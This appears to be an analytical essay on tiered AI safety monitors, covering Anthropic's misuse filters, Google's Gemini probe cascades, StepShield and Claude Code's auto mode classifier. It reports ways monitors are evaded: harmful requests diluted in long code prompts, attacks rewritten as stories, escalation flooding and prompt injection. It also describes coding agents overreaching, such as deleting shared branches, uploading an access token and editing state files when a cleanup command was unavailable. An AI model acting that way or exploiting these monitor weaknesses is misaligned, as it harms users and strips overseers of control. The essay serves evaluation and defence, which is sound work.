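No threshold or second tier can make up for a monitor that doesn't run. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For about eleven months, its biological weapons filters didn't run on its contractors' exchanges with its models. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to seek help with such weapons, but the company in effect approved all 133 million exchanges without any tier checking them.

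On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

This came three weeks after Anthropic called Fable 5.2's filters as robust as the previous ones. Both statements can be true, because the same miss rate does more harm when the model behind the filter is more capable. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them. A company that accepts this has to reduce its miss rate with each stronger model or delay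 the release as Anthropic did.

Amodei doesn't say in the statement whether the problem is in the first tier, the second or both. If the first tier is still a probe like the one from 2025 and approves too many harmful exchanges, a first step would be to escalate twice as much traffic, which would use only roughly another 1% of compute. This would catch attacks that score just below the current threshold, but not ones that the probe scores as entirely harmless.

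## Google's probes for Gemini: approve, block or ask a larger model

Anthropic's probe can approve an exchange but can't block one by itself. Google DeepMind tested a cascade in which the probe can do both. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) is the strongest published case for letting a tier that uses little compute decide by itself. The cascade checks only the prompts people send to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not the model's answers, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

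The probe gives each prompt a score, and the cascade compares it with two thresholds, t0 and t1:

- at or below t0, the probe approves the prompt
- between t0 and t1, a language model reads the prompt and decides
- at or above t1, the probe blocks the prompt

Suppose t0 is −2 and t1 is 4. A request for help sorting a mailing list scores −6, so the probe approves it. A request for working ransomware scores 7, so the probe blocks it. A question about how a famous computer worm spread scores 1, so the language model decides.

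As in the worked example, nearly all of the saving comes from approving prompts that score below the first threshold, t0. Blocking prompts that score above the second, t1, prevents some misses but also causes false alarms that no later tier can correct.

### What the weights imply about who gets approved

Google's researchers chose the thresholds by minimising a weighted error:

weighted error = (50 × false alarm rate on ordinary prompts + 5 × miss rate + 2 × false alarm rate on hard harmless prompts) ÷ (sum of the weights)

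Each set of test prompts adds its own term. The hard harmless prompts are legitimate security questions that look like attacks, such as asking how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten extra points of misses. This is less lenient towards attackers than it looks, because the two rates apply to groups of very different sizes. Among the million exchanges in the worked example, one point of false alarms is about 10,000 refused users and ten points of misses is 10 harmful exchanges, so the weights treat one miss as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If 1 exchange in 100 were harmful, the same weights would make a miss only about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that copies these weights needs to know its own base rate of harmful exchanges to work out how they trade misses against false alarms.

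Because hard harmless prompts have a low weight, false alarms for security professionals count less. The probe the researchers selected for further tests wrongly flags 6.71% of short security questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Google considers occasional mistakes of this kind acceptable.

An earlier version of the work gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the same type of probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts, but it missed 16.71% of short attacks, compared with 8.58% at a weight of 5. For attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, the miss rate was 69.61%, compared with 42.46%. The researchers raised the weight because the miss rates were so high. Much of what a probe tier approves depends on a weight like this, which developers have to choose.

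The researchers set the thresholds using only short prompts, both ordinary requests and plain attacks. They also trained the probe on hard harmless questions and whole conversations, but kept the very long prompts, known jailbreaks and rewritten attacks for the final tests.

### Why asking the larger model less can reduce errors

The table compares the selected probe, using a single threshold, with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading every prompt.

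| Test prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Hard harmless prompts, flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Hard harmless conversations, flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation, missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
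| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Flash has the lower weighted error overall (2.04% against 2.64%), but the two are good at different things, so a combination can have a lower error than either alone. An invented set of six prompts shows how.

| Probe score | The prompt is really | Flash would call it |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | harmless | harmless |
| −4 | harmless | harmful |
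| −1 | harmful | harmful |
| 1 | harmless | harmless |
| 3 | harmful | harmless |
| 6 | harmful | harmful |

Flash alone makes two mistakes, on the prompts the probe scores at −4 and 3. The probe alone, with a threshold of 0, also makes two, on the prompts it scores at −1 and 1. A cascade with t0 at −2 and t1 at 2 makes none and sends only two of the six prompts to Flash. Sending the other four to Flash would bring back both of Flash's mistakes.

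The researchers find the thresholds in much the same way. They start with Flash classifying every prompt, then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of the probe's score range, each time choosing those that add the least error per Flash call saved. The added error can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

At its best setting, the cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. Sending more prompts to Flash raised the error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives the share sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts cost the same, a fiftieth of the cost would mean 2%, so either the prompts sent to Flash are shorter than average or the figures come from slightly different settings.

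Gemini 2.5 Pro is bigger and more expensive than Flash, but it was a worse second tier at every level of cost. Used alone, it missed 16.01% of short attacks, nearly twice as many as Flash. A company should test its candidates for the second tier rather than assume the most capable model will work best.

The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The researchers trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data, so another 100 could produce a noticeably better or worse probe. They also picked the best setting using the test results, which makes it look slightly better than it is. I think there is good evidence that the cascade is about as accurate as Flash for 2% of the cost, which would be enough for most companies, but only weak evidence that it is more accurate.

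A bigger problem is that the researchers report only the cascade's total error, with no breakdown by type of prompt. The weights favor avoiding false alarms, so the total can fall while one kind of miss rises. For the same reason, the extra error from sending more prompts to Flash may be mostly false alarms. A company that worries more about attackers than about complaints might sensibly send more prompts to Flash than Google's best setting does.

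### A harmful request among 900,000 tokens of code

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several whole software projects. To test prompts this long, the researchers added public code to ordinary coding requests until the average prompt had more than 900,000 tokens. They made long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last project.

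| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over the text | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Standard attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Selected probe (maximum over windows) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Probe that takes the maximum over single tokens | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% |
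| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Averaging fails for the same reason it fails against good-word attacks on spam filters. Suppose a harmful request has 10 tokens that score +8 each, every token of ordinary code scores −1, and the probe flags any input that averages above 0. The request alone averages +8. With 80 tokens of code added, the average is (10 × 8 − 80 × 1) ÷ 90 = 0, so the probe no longer flags it. With 900,000 tokens of code, the average is almost exactly −1, the same as for code alone.

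An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others when it averages their scores. Suppose a prompt has 10 harmful tokens that score +8 each, code tokens that score −1 each, and the probe gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of a code token. With 1,000 tokens of code, the average is (1,000 × 8 − 1,000 × 1) ÷ 2,000 = +3.5, and the probe catches the attack. With 900,000 tokens of code, the average is about −0.99, and the probe misses it. Enough code can outweigh the harmful tokens despite their extra weight, which is why this kind of probe can look excellent on short prompts and then miss 88% of long attacks.

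The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of 10 neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest of these averages. In the example, the window with the request scores +8 however much code surrounds it. With a real probe, code added after the request can't lower that score, but code added before it can, as with Anthropic's probe.

This also causes more false alarms on long prompts, as the any-segment rule does for spam. If mistakes were independent, a probe that wrongly flagged one token in 520,000 would flag 82% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens. The probe with the single-token maximum behaved roughly this way. On short prompts, it flagged only 1.12% of ordinary requests, so a company that tested only short prompts might not notice the problem. By the same calculation, the selected probe's 1.23% corresponds to about one mistake in 70 million windows. Averaging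 over 10 tokens first helps for the same reason as in Anthropic's probe.

With a false positive rate of 1.23%, the selected probe still flags about one in 80 long harmless prompts. If it blocks them, it wrongly refuses users such as a programmer with a large project. If it escalates one, Flash has to read 900,000 tokens, as much as in 900 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. The share of prompts that a cascade escalates can therefore be a poor guide to how much compute it uses.

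Training an attention probe on long prompts also works, but in Google's tests it made training 22 times as expensive. Alfano and colleagues' cyber probe instead carries a small memory forward from token to token. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to about a million tokens, while a probe that used a form of attention averaging flagged 1.62%. Both their probe and the language models they compared it with got worse at finding harm as the text before the harm grew longer.

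Escalating to a language model doesn't necessarily avoid dilution. Flash Lite, the smallest Gemini model in the test, missed more than half of the long attacks. *LongGuard* (2026) measured the cause in six guard models by adding harmless filler around an unsafe passage until the text had grown from 250 to 32,000 tokens. The share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. Repeating the passage to fill the same length raised its share, so the filler caused the drop, not the length. A plain average would have diluted the passage far more, because the text grew 128-fold, but a company still needs to test its second tier on long prompts before relying on it.

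### Two other cascades with a cheap tier that decides

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a cascade inside a single probe. It starts with the usual weighted sum of activations. If that isn't conclusive, it adds products of two activations, then products of three, and so on up to five:

score = b + Σ wᵢaᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + …

The products let the probe respond to combinations. For example, if one activation is high when a text mentions poisons and another is high when it contains a request for instructions, their product is high only when the text contains both.

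After each step, the cascade converts the score into a probability of harm and stops if that probability is low or high enough, for example below 10% or above 90%. The plain weighted sum can therefore approve or block a prompt before the cascade calculates any products. Stopping early was often about as accurate as running every step, and on average it used only slightly more of the probe's parameters than the weighted sum alone.

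However, the full probe needs so little compute that letting the first step approve prompts would save very little. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, the probe has about 1.4 million parameters and runs once per prompt, while the model itself needs roughly 27 billion multiplications for every token. A company could therefore run all five steps on every prompt and never let the first one approve anything. The gain would be small, though, since the full probe's F1 on the main test was 88.5%, against 86.9% for the weighted sum. The probe also averages the activations over the whole prompt, the method that missed 99% of Google's long attacks.

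*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade with a much weaker first tier. The cascade monitors AI agents that write and run code, looking for steps that go beyond the task, such as copying passwords to an outside server. The first tier uses 847 fixed text patterns to give each step a confidence score. It classifies a step as harmful at 0.80 or above and as harmless at 0.40 or below. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judges the steps in between.

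The patterns settled 74.2% of steps, which reduced the cost of checking 1,000 steps from 30 cents to about 8 cents. The table shows the effect on accuracy across 108 harmful runs and 108 harmless ones.

| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 95.4% | 5.6% |

The cascade saved 22 cents per 1,000 steps, but it missed 26 harmful runs instead of 5 and wrongly flagged 48 harmless runs instead of 6. For almost any company, that saving is far too small to justify the extra errors.

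Even the 75.9% overstates how well the cascade detected harm, because a run counted as caught if the monitor flagged any step, including a harmless one before the agent did anything wrong. The patterns often flagged harmful runs too early, on average five steps before the harm began. The cascade flagged only about 30% of harmful runs within three steps of the start of the harm, compared with about 85% for GPT-4.1-mini alone.

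The cascade has the same two thresholds as Google's, so the difference must come from the first tier. Google's probe is nearly as accurate as Flash overall and better on some kinds of prompt. The text patterns are far worse than GPT-4.1-mini, and their high confidence scores are weak evidence that they are right. Before a company lets the first tier decide inputs with extreme scores, it should run the second tier on a sample of them and compare the results.

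### Prompts written to get past the monitor

None of the evidence for the polynomial probe or the StepShield cascade comes from tests in which attackers tried to fool the low-compute tier. Oldfield and colleagues' main test set includes many adversarial prompts, but nobody wrote them to fool this probe. Felicia and colleagues had language models generate the runs from descriptions of 127 kinds of incident. An attacker who knew the text patterns could probably avoid them quite easily, since the same command can be written in many ways.

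To test known jailbreaks, Google's researchers applied publicly available tricks, such as adding a special string of characters, to their collection of short attacks. The selected probe missed 2.41% of these and Flash missed 8.74%, so the probe would be the better monitor if attackers used only tricks like these.

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the rewritten attacks by turning each harmful request into part of a story. Another model checked that Gemini's answer was still as harmful as the answer to the original request would have been. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these prompts and Flash missed 20.65%, so using the probe alone instead of Flash would add about 22 misses per 100 rewritten attacks. The cascade should miss fewer than the probe alone because Flash reads the uncertain prompts, but the paper doesn't report how many rewritten prompts score below t0 and are approved without reaching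 Flash.

The researchers call this test "adaptive red teaming", but the attacker got only one try per request and no feedback. They had first given the attacking model up to ten turns, and after each one it was told whether it had got past the monitor. This did no better than the same number of fresh first attempts. They then used an automated search to improve the rewriting instructions, which raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

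An AI attacker from 2025 couldn't make use of feedback, but this is only mildly reassuring because fresh attempts are easy to make. If each rewrite had an independent 42.46% chance of getting past the probe, an attacker with three rewrites would have an 81% chance of getting at least one through. Against Flash, the chance would be 50%. The real chances are probably lower, since some requests are harder to disguise than others. Google's researchers acknowledge that their methods "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

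Attackers can also target the escalation step of a two-threshold cascade. Sun and colleagues showed that crafted inputs can make a cascade escalate unnecessarily, which increased token use by up to 148.9% in their tests. An attacker could flood a monitor with prompts that score between t0 and t1, and an operator under pressure to cut costs might respond by raising t0, which would approve more inputs.

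Choosing thresholds at random would make the monitor easier to exploit. A company can hit an exact budget by switching at random between a strict pair of thresholds and a lax one, but an attacker could then resend a prompt until the monitor applied the lax pair. Google's researchers found that the setting with the lowest error never requires random switching. Random audits don't have the same weakness, because they only add checks to prompts that would otherwise go through.

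The most recent test, from November 2026, is more encouraging, but it also used an attacker that had never received feedback from the probe. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks by this automated attacker, which had adapted to their language model's own defences. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts succeeded. With the probe's threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data, only 0.56% both succeeded and went unflagged. Those included at least one attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested, and an attacker who could see the probe's decisions could build on them.

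## Claude Code's auto mode: approving the actions of an AI agent

Auto mode is part of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that programmers use to edit code, run commands and contact other services. Unlike Google's probes, which check users' requests, it checks the actions the model is about to take on a user's computer. A command can do damage as soon as it runs, so the check has to finish before the command starts.

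Claude Code originally asked the user before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them, a problem it calls approval fatigue. Some users switched the requests off. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. By November, auto mode was the default for terminal sessions on every plan.

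The classifier's main target is an agent that is trying to help and goes too far. Anthropic's incident log includes cases in which Claude deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Nobody was trying to fool a monitor in these cases, so they resemble mammography screening more than spam filtering. But unlike a tumour, an agent that meets an obstacle looks for another way to finish its task, and it may find one that isn't checked.

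### Two commands on their way through

An action can get approval at four points, in this order:

1. Claude Code approves tools that only read or search, and commands that match a rule the user has written in advance.
2. It approves edits to files inside the project folder, because version control (a record of every change) lets the user review and undo them.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a language model, which gives a one-word verdict. Its instructions are to "err on the side of blocking".
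4. If that first stage flags the action, the same model reads the same input again, reasons about it and decides.

Only the second stage of the classifier can block an action, unless a user has written a rule forbidding it. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and usually Sonnet 5 by November.

Suppose a user asks Claude to fix a failing test. Claude opens the test and edits a source file, and neither step reaches the classifier. It then runs the project's tests with a shell command, which the first stage will usually approve. If the first stage flags the command as a precaution, the second stage approves it because running tests is part of fixing one, and the user notices only a short delay.

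Now suppose the user says "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of the code, and some of them sit on a server that the whole team uses. Claude lists the branches on the server, picks the ones that look old and issues a command to delete them. The first stage flags the command. The second stage should block it because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Claude then gets the reason for the block, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the decision.

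### The careful stage approves more danger than the fast one

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages | Share of flagged actions that the second stage released |
|---|---|---|---|
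| Ordinary calls, flagged or blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Overreaching actions, missed | 6.6% | 17% | 11% |
| Synthetic data leaks, missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% |

The second stage is good at the job Anthropic gave it, releasing about 810 of the roughly 850 harmless calls that the first stage had flagged. But it also released dangerous actions, including 10.4% of the overreaching ones and 3.9% of the leaks. In both tests, the second stage, which is slower and reasons, approved more dangerous actions than the first, which is fast and doesn't reason.

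Some increase was inevitable, because a second stage that reads only flagged actions can add misses but never remove any.

The 6.6% that the first stage lets through is the usual loss in a cascade, because nothing rechecks what the first stage does not flag. The same problem appears in research on using a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger one. In auto mode, this is the smaller part of the loss. If the first stage escalated every action, the second would still release the same 10.4%, so removing the first stage's power to approve would prevent at most 6.6 of the 17 percentage points. It would probably prevent fewer, since both stages use the same model and input.

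The sample of 52 is very small. A miss rate of 17% is about nine actions, and if these 52 were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The difference of 10.4 points is five or six actions. (6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it isn't random and leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The leak figures are based on many more cases, but Anthropic generated those cases itself.

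### Weak signs of consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force push (a command that overwrites shared history), but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to later actions.

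In the branch example, the second stage would make this mistake if it reasoned that the user had asked for a cleanup and that deleting branches is a cleanup, so the command was fine. Each step is plausible. A stage that has to answer immediately has less opportunity to build such an argument, which may be why it makes this mistake less often.

Dangerous actions are also rare, so any given flag is probably wrong. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, which is a guess, about 99% of the flags are false alarms, and the second stage lets through one more dangerous action for every 810 or so false alarms it clears. Whether that is a good trade depends on the dangerous action, since a false alarm usually leads to a single retry, while deleting a production database can set a company back by weeks.

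Anthropic couldn't let the first stage do the blocking, however, because its false alarms would bring back the approval requests that auto mode was meant to remove. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 calls, compared with 5,000 calls at 0.4%.

Anthropic could let the first stage's suspicion affect the final decision after escalation, as it does in its jailbreak monitor, where the second tier can't clear an exchange alone. In auto mode, the first stage gives only a yes or no, and the second stage's verdict replaces it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions about consent and found no fix that "doesn't cost more than it gains".

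### Keeping the agent's arguments out of the check

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because an agent can produce a persuasive reason for almost anything, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved the step earlier. It also removes tool results (file contents, web pages and command outputs) to guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. If Claude reads a web page containing instructions to send a password file to a stranger and tries to follow them, the classifier sees the attempt to send the file but not the page.

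Adding the explanations and tool results back made the classifier worse on the overreach test. Removing the user's messages along with them produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things users had clearly asked for. The user's messages therefore work like evidence that a file is harmless in a malware detector. They prevent many false alarms, but the second stage also misreads them when it releases something dangerous.

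Filtering out tool results can keep the classifier from recognizing a wrong action. If the user says "cancel my job" and Claude cancels job 4127, the classifier can't tell whose job that is, because the list of jobs was a tool result. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, using a checker modelled on a similar product. Even when the user's request stated exactly which jobs the agent could touch, the checker missed 60% of wrong cancellations without tool results and 4% with them.

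Anthropic has since restored some of the facts missing from the classifier's input by having Claude Code collect them itself. For example, before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for such work and shows the classifier the result. This seems better than showing the classifier all tool results, because it supplies the missing fact without most of the text that an attacker might control.

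### Rules and edits that skip the classifier

A user's allow rule approves a command before the classifier runs, so the command skips the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that, as of June, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing every shell command. Another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing every command that starts with "python", a program that runs any code it is given. The share of users with rules for shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

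If auto mode had applied those rules, the classifier would have checked few of the riskiest commands for almost half of these users. Auto mode therefore suspends the broadest rules while it is on and restores them afterwards. Users had written these rules to avoid constant approval requests, so they no longer need them in auto mode. Anthropic admits that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete.

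Commands that match a narrow rule, such as one for running a project's tests, still skip the classifier. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that such a rule can approve a destructive command if the user didn't foresee a particular option or file name. A setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier regardless of these rules, which delays each one. It is off by default, which is reasonable for a hobby project but harder to defend on a machine with access to customers' data.

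Edits inside the project are the larger gap. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, which used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files. Claude made 253 changes, of which 36.8% were project edits that the classifier never read. When the usual command for a cleanup wasn't available, Claude often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. On cleanup tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions that went too far.

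The argument that users can undo an edit is sound for source code but weaker when a file controls something outside the project. Anthropic now sends edits to certain protected files, including some settings, to the classifier even if the files are in the project folder. Edits to ordinary project files still skip the classifier.

### Actions that no stage may approve

By August, Anthropic had added "hard denies", actions that the classifier must block whatever the user has said. The built-in hard deny covers sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

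For less extreme dangers, the user's consent still counts, but the current rules set a higher standard for it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it leaves out the branch. An approval normally covers one action. These rules target the mistakes behind the 17%, but Anthropic hasn't published a new result on the 52 actions, so it is unclear how much they help.

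A hard deny prevents the second stage from misjudging consent. It doesn't help if the classifier fails to recognise a leak, and it can't apply to a command that a narrow allow rule has already approved. It is also fairly easy to remove by accident, because Anthropic explains that a user who writes a new list of hard denies without a marker for the defaults discards the built-in rule.

An organisation that wants a firmer ban can write an ordinary deny rule. Claude Code applies this rule before the classifier, and no consent can override it. The rule matches the text of a command, so it may not catch the same action written differently. The classifier can recognise the action in many forms but sometimes makes mistakes. Using both is sensible because either can block the action.

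Auto mode also blocks an action if the classifier fails or returns something unreadable. This is the right default, but it can make a classifier look better than it is. When Yang and colleagues replaced Sonnet 5 with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but Opus had refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests, and each refusal counted as a block. On another set of 224 legitimate actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

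### What people catch

Anthropic compared auto mode with its alternative, a person clicking "approve". A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Given the same 1,053 commands, auto mode stopped 937, or 89%.

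| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who has to approve everything is therefore a very weak last tier.

Fatigue explains part of this. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But they approved most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so shorter sessions wouldn't fix the problem. How people see the decision seems to matter more. By August, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission requests, yet they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. A plan contains something worth reading, and users see it once rather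 than fifty times.

The comparison probably favours auto mode somewhat. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where losing a file would not have harmed them, though they knew someone was evaluating them. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", and a command that the vendor swaps in probably has no earlier message that seems to authorise it, so misread consent, the main cause of the misses on real overreach, would rarely arise. These differences come nowhere near explaining a gap of 75 percentage points.

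Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who reads every command carefully, and advises against using it in place of careful review on important infrastructure. *How we contain Claude across products* adds that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt Claude more often. They have in effect shifted from checking each step to watching the direction of the whole task, which works only if they notice when it goes off course.

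### Attacks on auto mode

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that the classifier missed, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Part of that drop comes from attacks that Anthropic had seen. On a separate set that Apollo held back, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new one would be about 8% (6% + 2% × 88%), so most of the improvement seems real. Anthropic rightly says the 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary work, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

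A second company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% with auto mode off. The models ignored nearly all of the injections without the classifier, so it had almost nothing left to catch. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who tuned them to the current models and the classifier might do better.

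Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the comparison with people, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Later that month, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got harmful code past auto mode in a claimed 80% of attempts.

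### Independent tests and missing information

Most of the figures above come from Anthropic or from companies it paid. Independent results are much worse, largely because the researchers chose harder tasks. In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. Among the 160 actions that the classifier read, which exclude the project edits, it missed 70.3% of such actions and wrongly blocked 31.9% of legitimate ones.

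Every request was deliberately ambiguous, so this result doesn't contradict the 17%. It shows how auto mode performs when users are vague about the target, as they often are.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test in November with newer versions. Auto mode blocked 11 of 24 actions that went too far (46%) and 19 of 52 legitimate ones (37%), which is not a statistically significant difference. In repeat checks of the same 24 actions, it blocked 14 one time and 8 another, so a single run on a sample this small, including Anthropic's sample of 52, gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

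Yang and colleagues then found a likely cause. Across Claude Code and two competing products, 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. For example, one user asked the agent to remove old files, but only the researchers' answer key said that the files had to be the user's own. When the researchers added one sentence to each request stating what Claude could touch, auto mode's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarms from 42% to 2%. The added information reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do.

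Auto mode was partly responsible for the earlier misses. Anthropic's instructions treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a vague request should have led to more blocks. The fix takes users little effort. When the agents did the tasks again with the extra sentence, none attempted an action that went too far. But those sentences came from the answer key, and real users will write less complete ones.

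OpenAI's Codex, one of the other two products, made a mistake much like the one behind Anthropic's 17%. In both cases, the checker identified the problem but did not block the action. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. With the limits stated, it rated 30 of the overreaching actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

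A command's name may also not show what it does. For example, "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but it follows instructions in a project file, and those instructions could delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a harmful tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. They then replaced the classifier with a check that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports what changed and undoes the changes if the verdict is to block. This reduced the share of tasks ending in harm to 6.9%, and the check blocked 2.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

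These runs used a small OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so the 62.7% isn't a fair measure of auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The comparison is still useful because both checks used the same two models and differed in what they could observe. Even a stronger classifier would lack the contents of files it wasn't shown. Running commands before deciding whether to approve them also has limits, since undoing a command doesn't retrieve data that has already left the machine. Wu and colleagues switched off the network for this reason.

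The classifier also can't do much when the dangerous request comes from the user. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, found that auto mode allowed every call it tested when the user's own message asked for the call. Auto mode should mostly allow what users ask for, but users can be tricked. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste in a prompt that, among routine steps, told Claude to send login details to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The hard deny for data leaks, added later, is meant for cases like this.

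Anthropic concluded from the exercise that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as blocking the outside connection and keeping the login details out of reach. Willison had argued for such limits on the day auto mode launched, because a sandbox (an enclosed environment with fixed limits on file and network access) applies its rules consistently, unlike a language model. Claude Code's optional sandbox, which predates auto mode, cut permission requests by 84% because most actions inside it can do too little damage to need approval.
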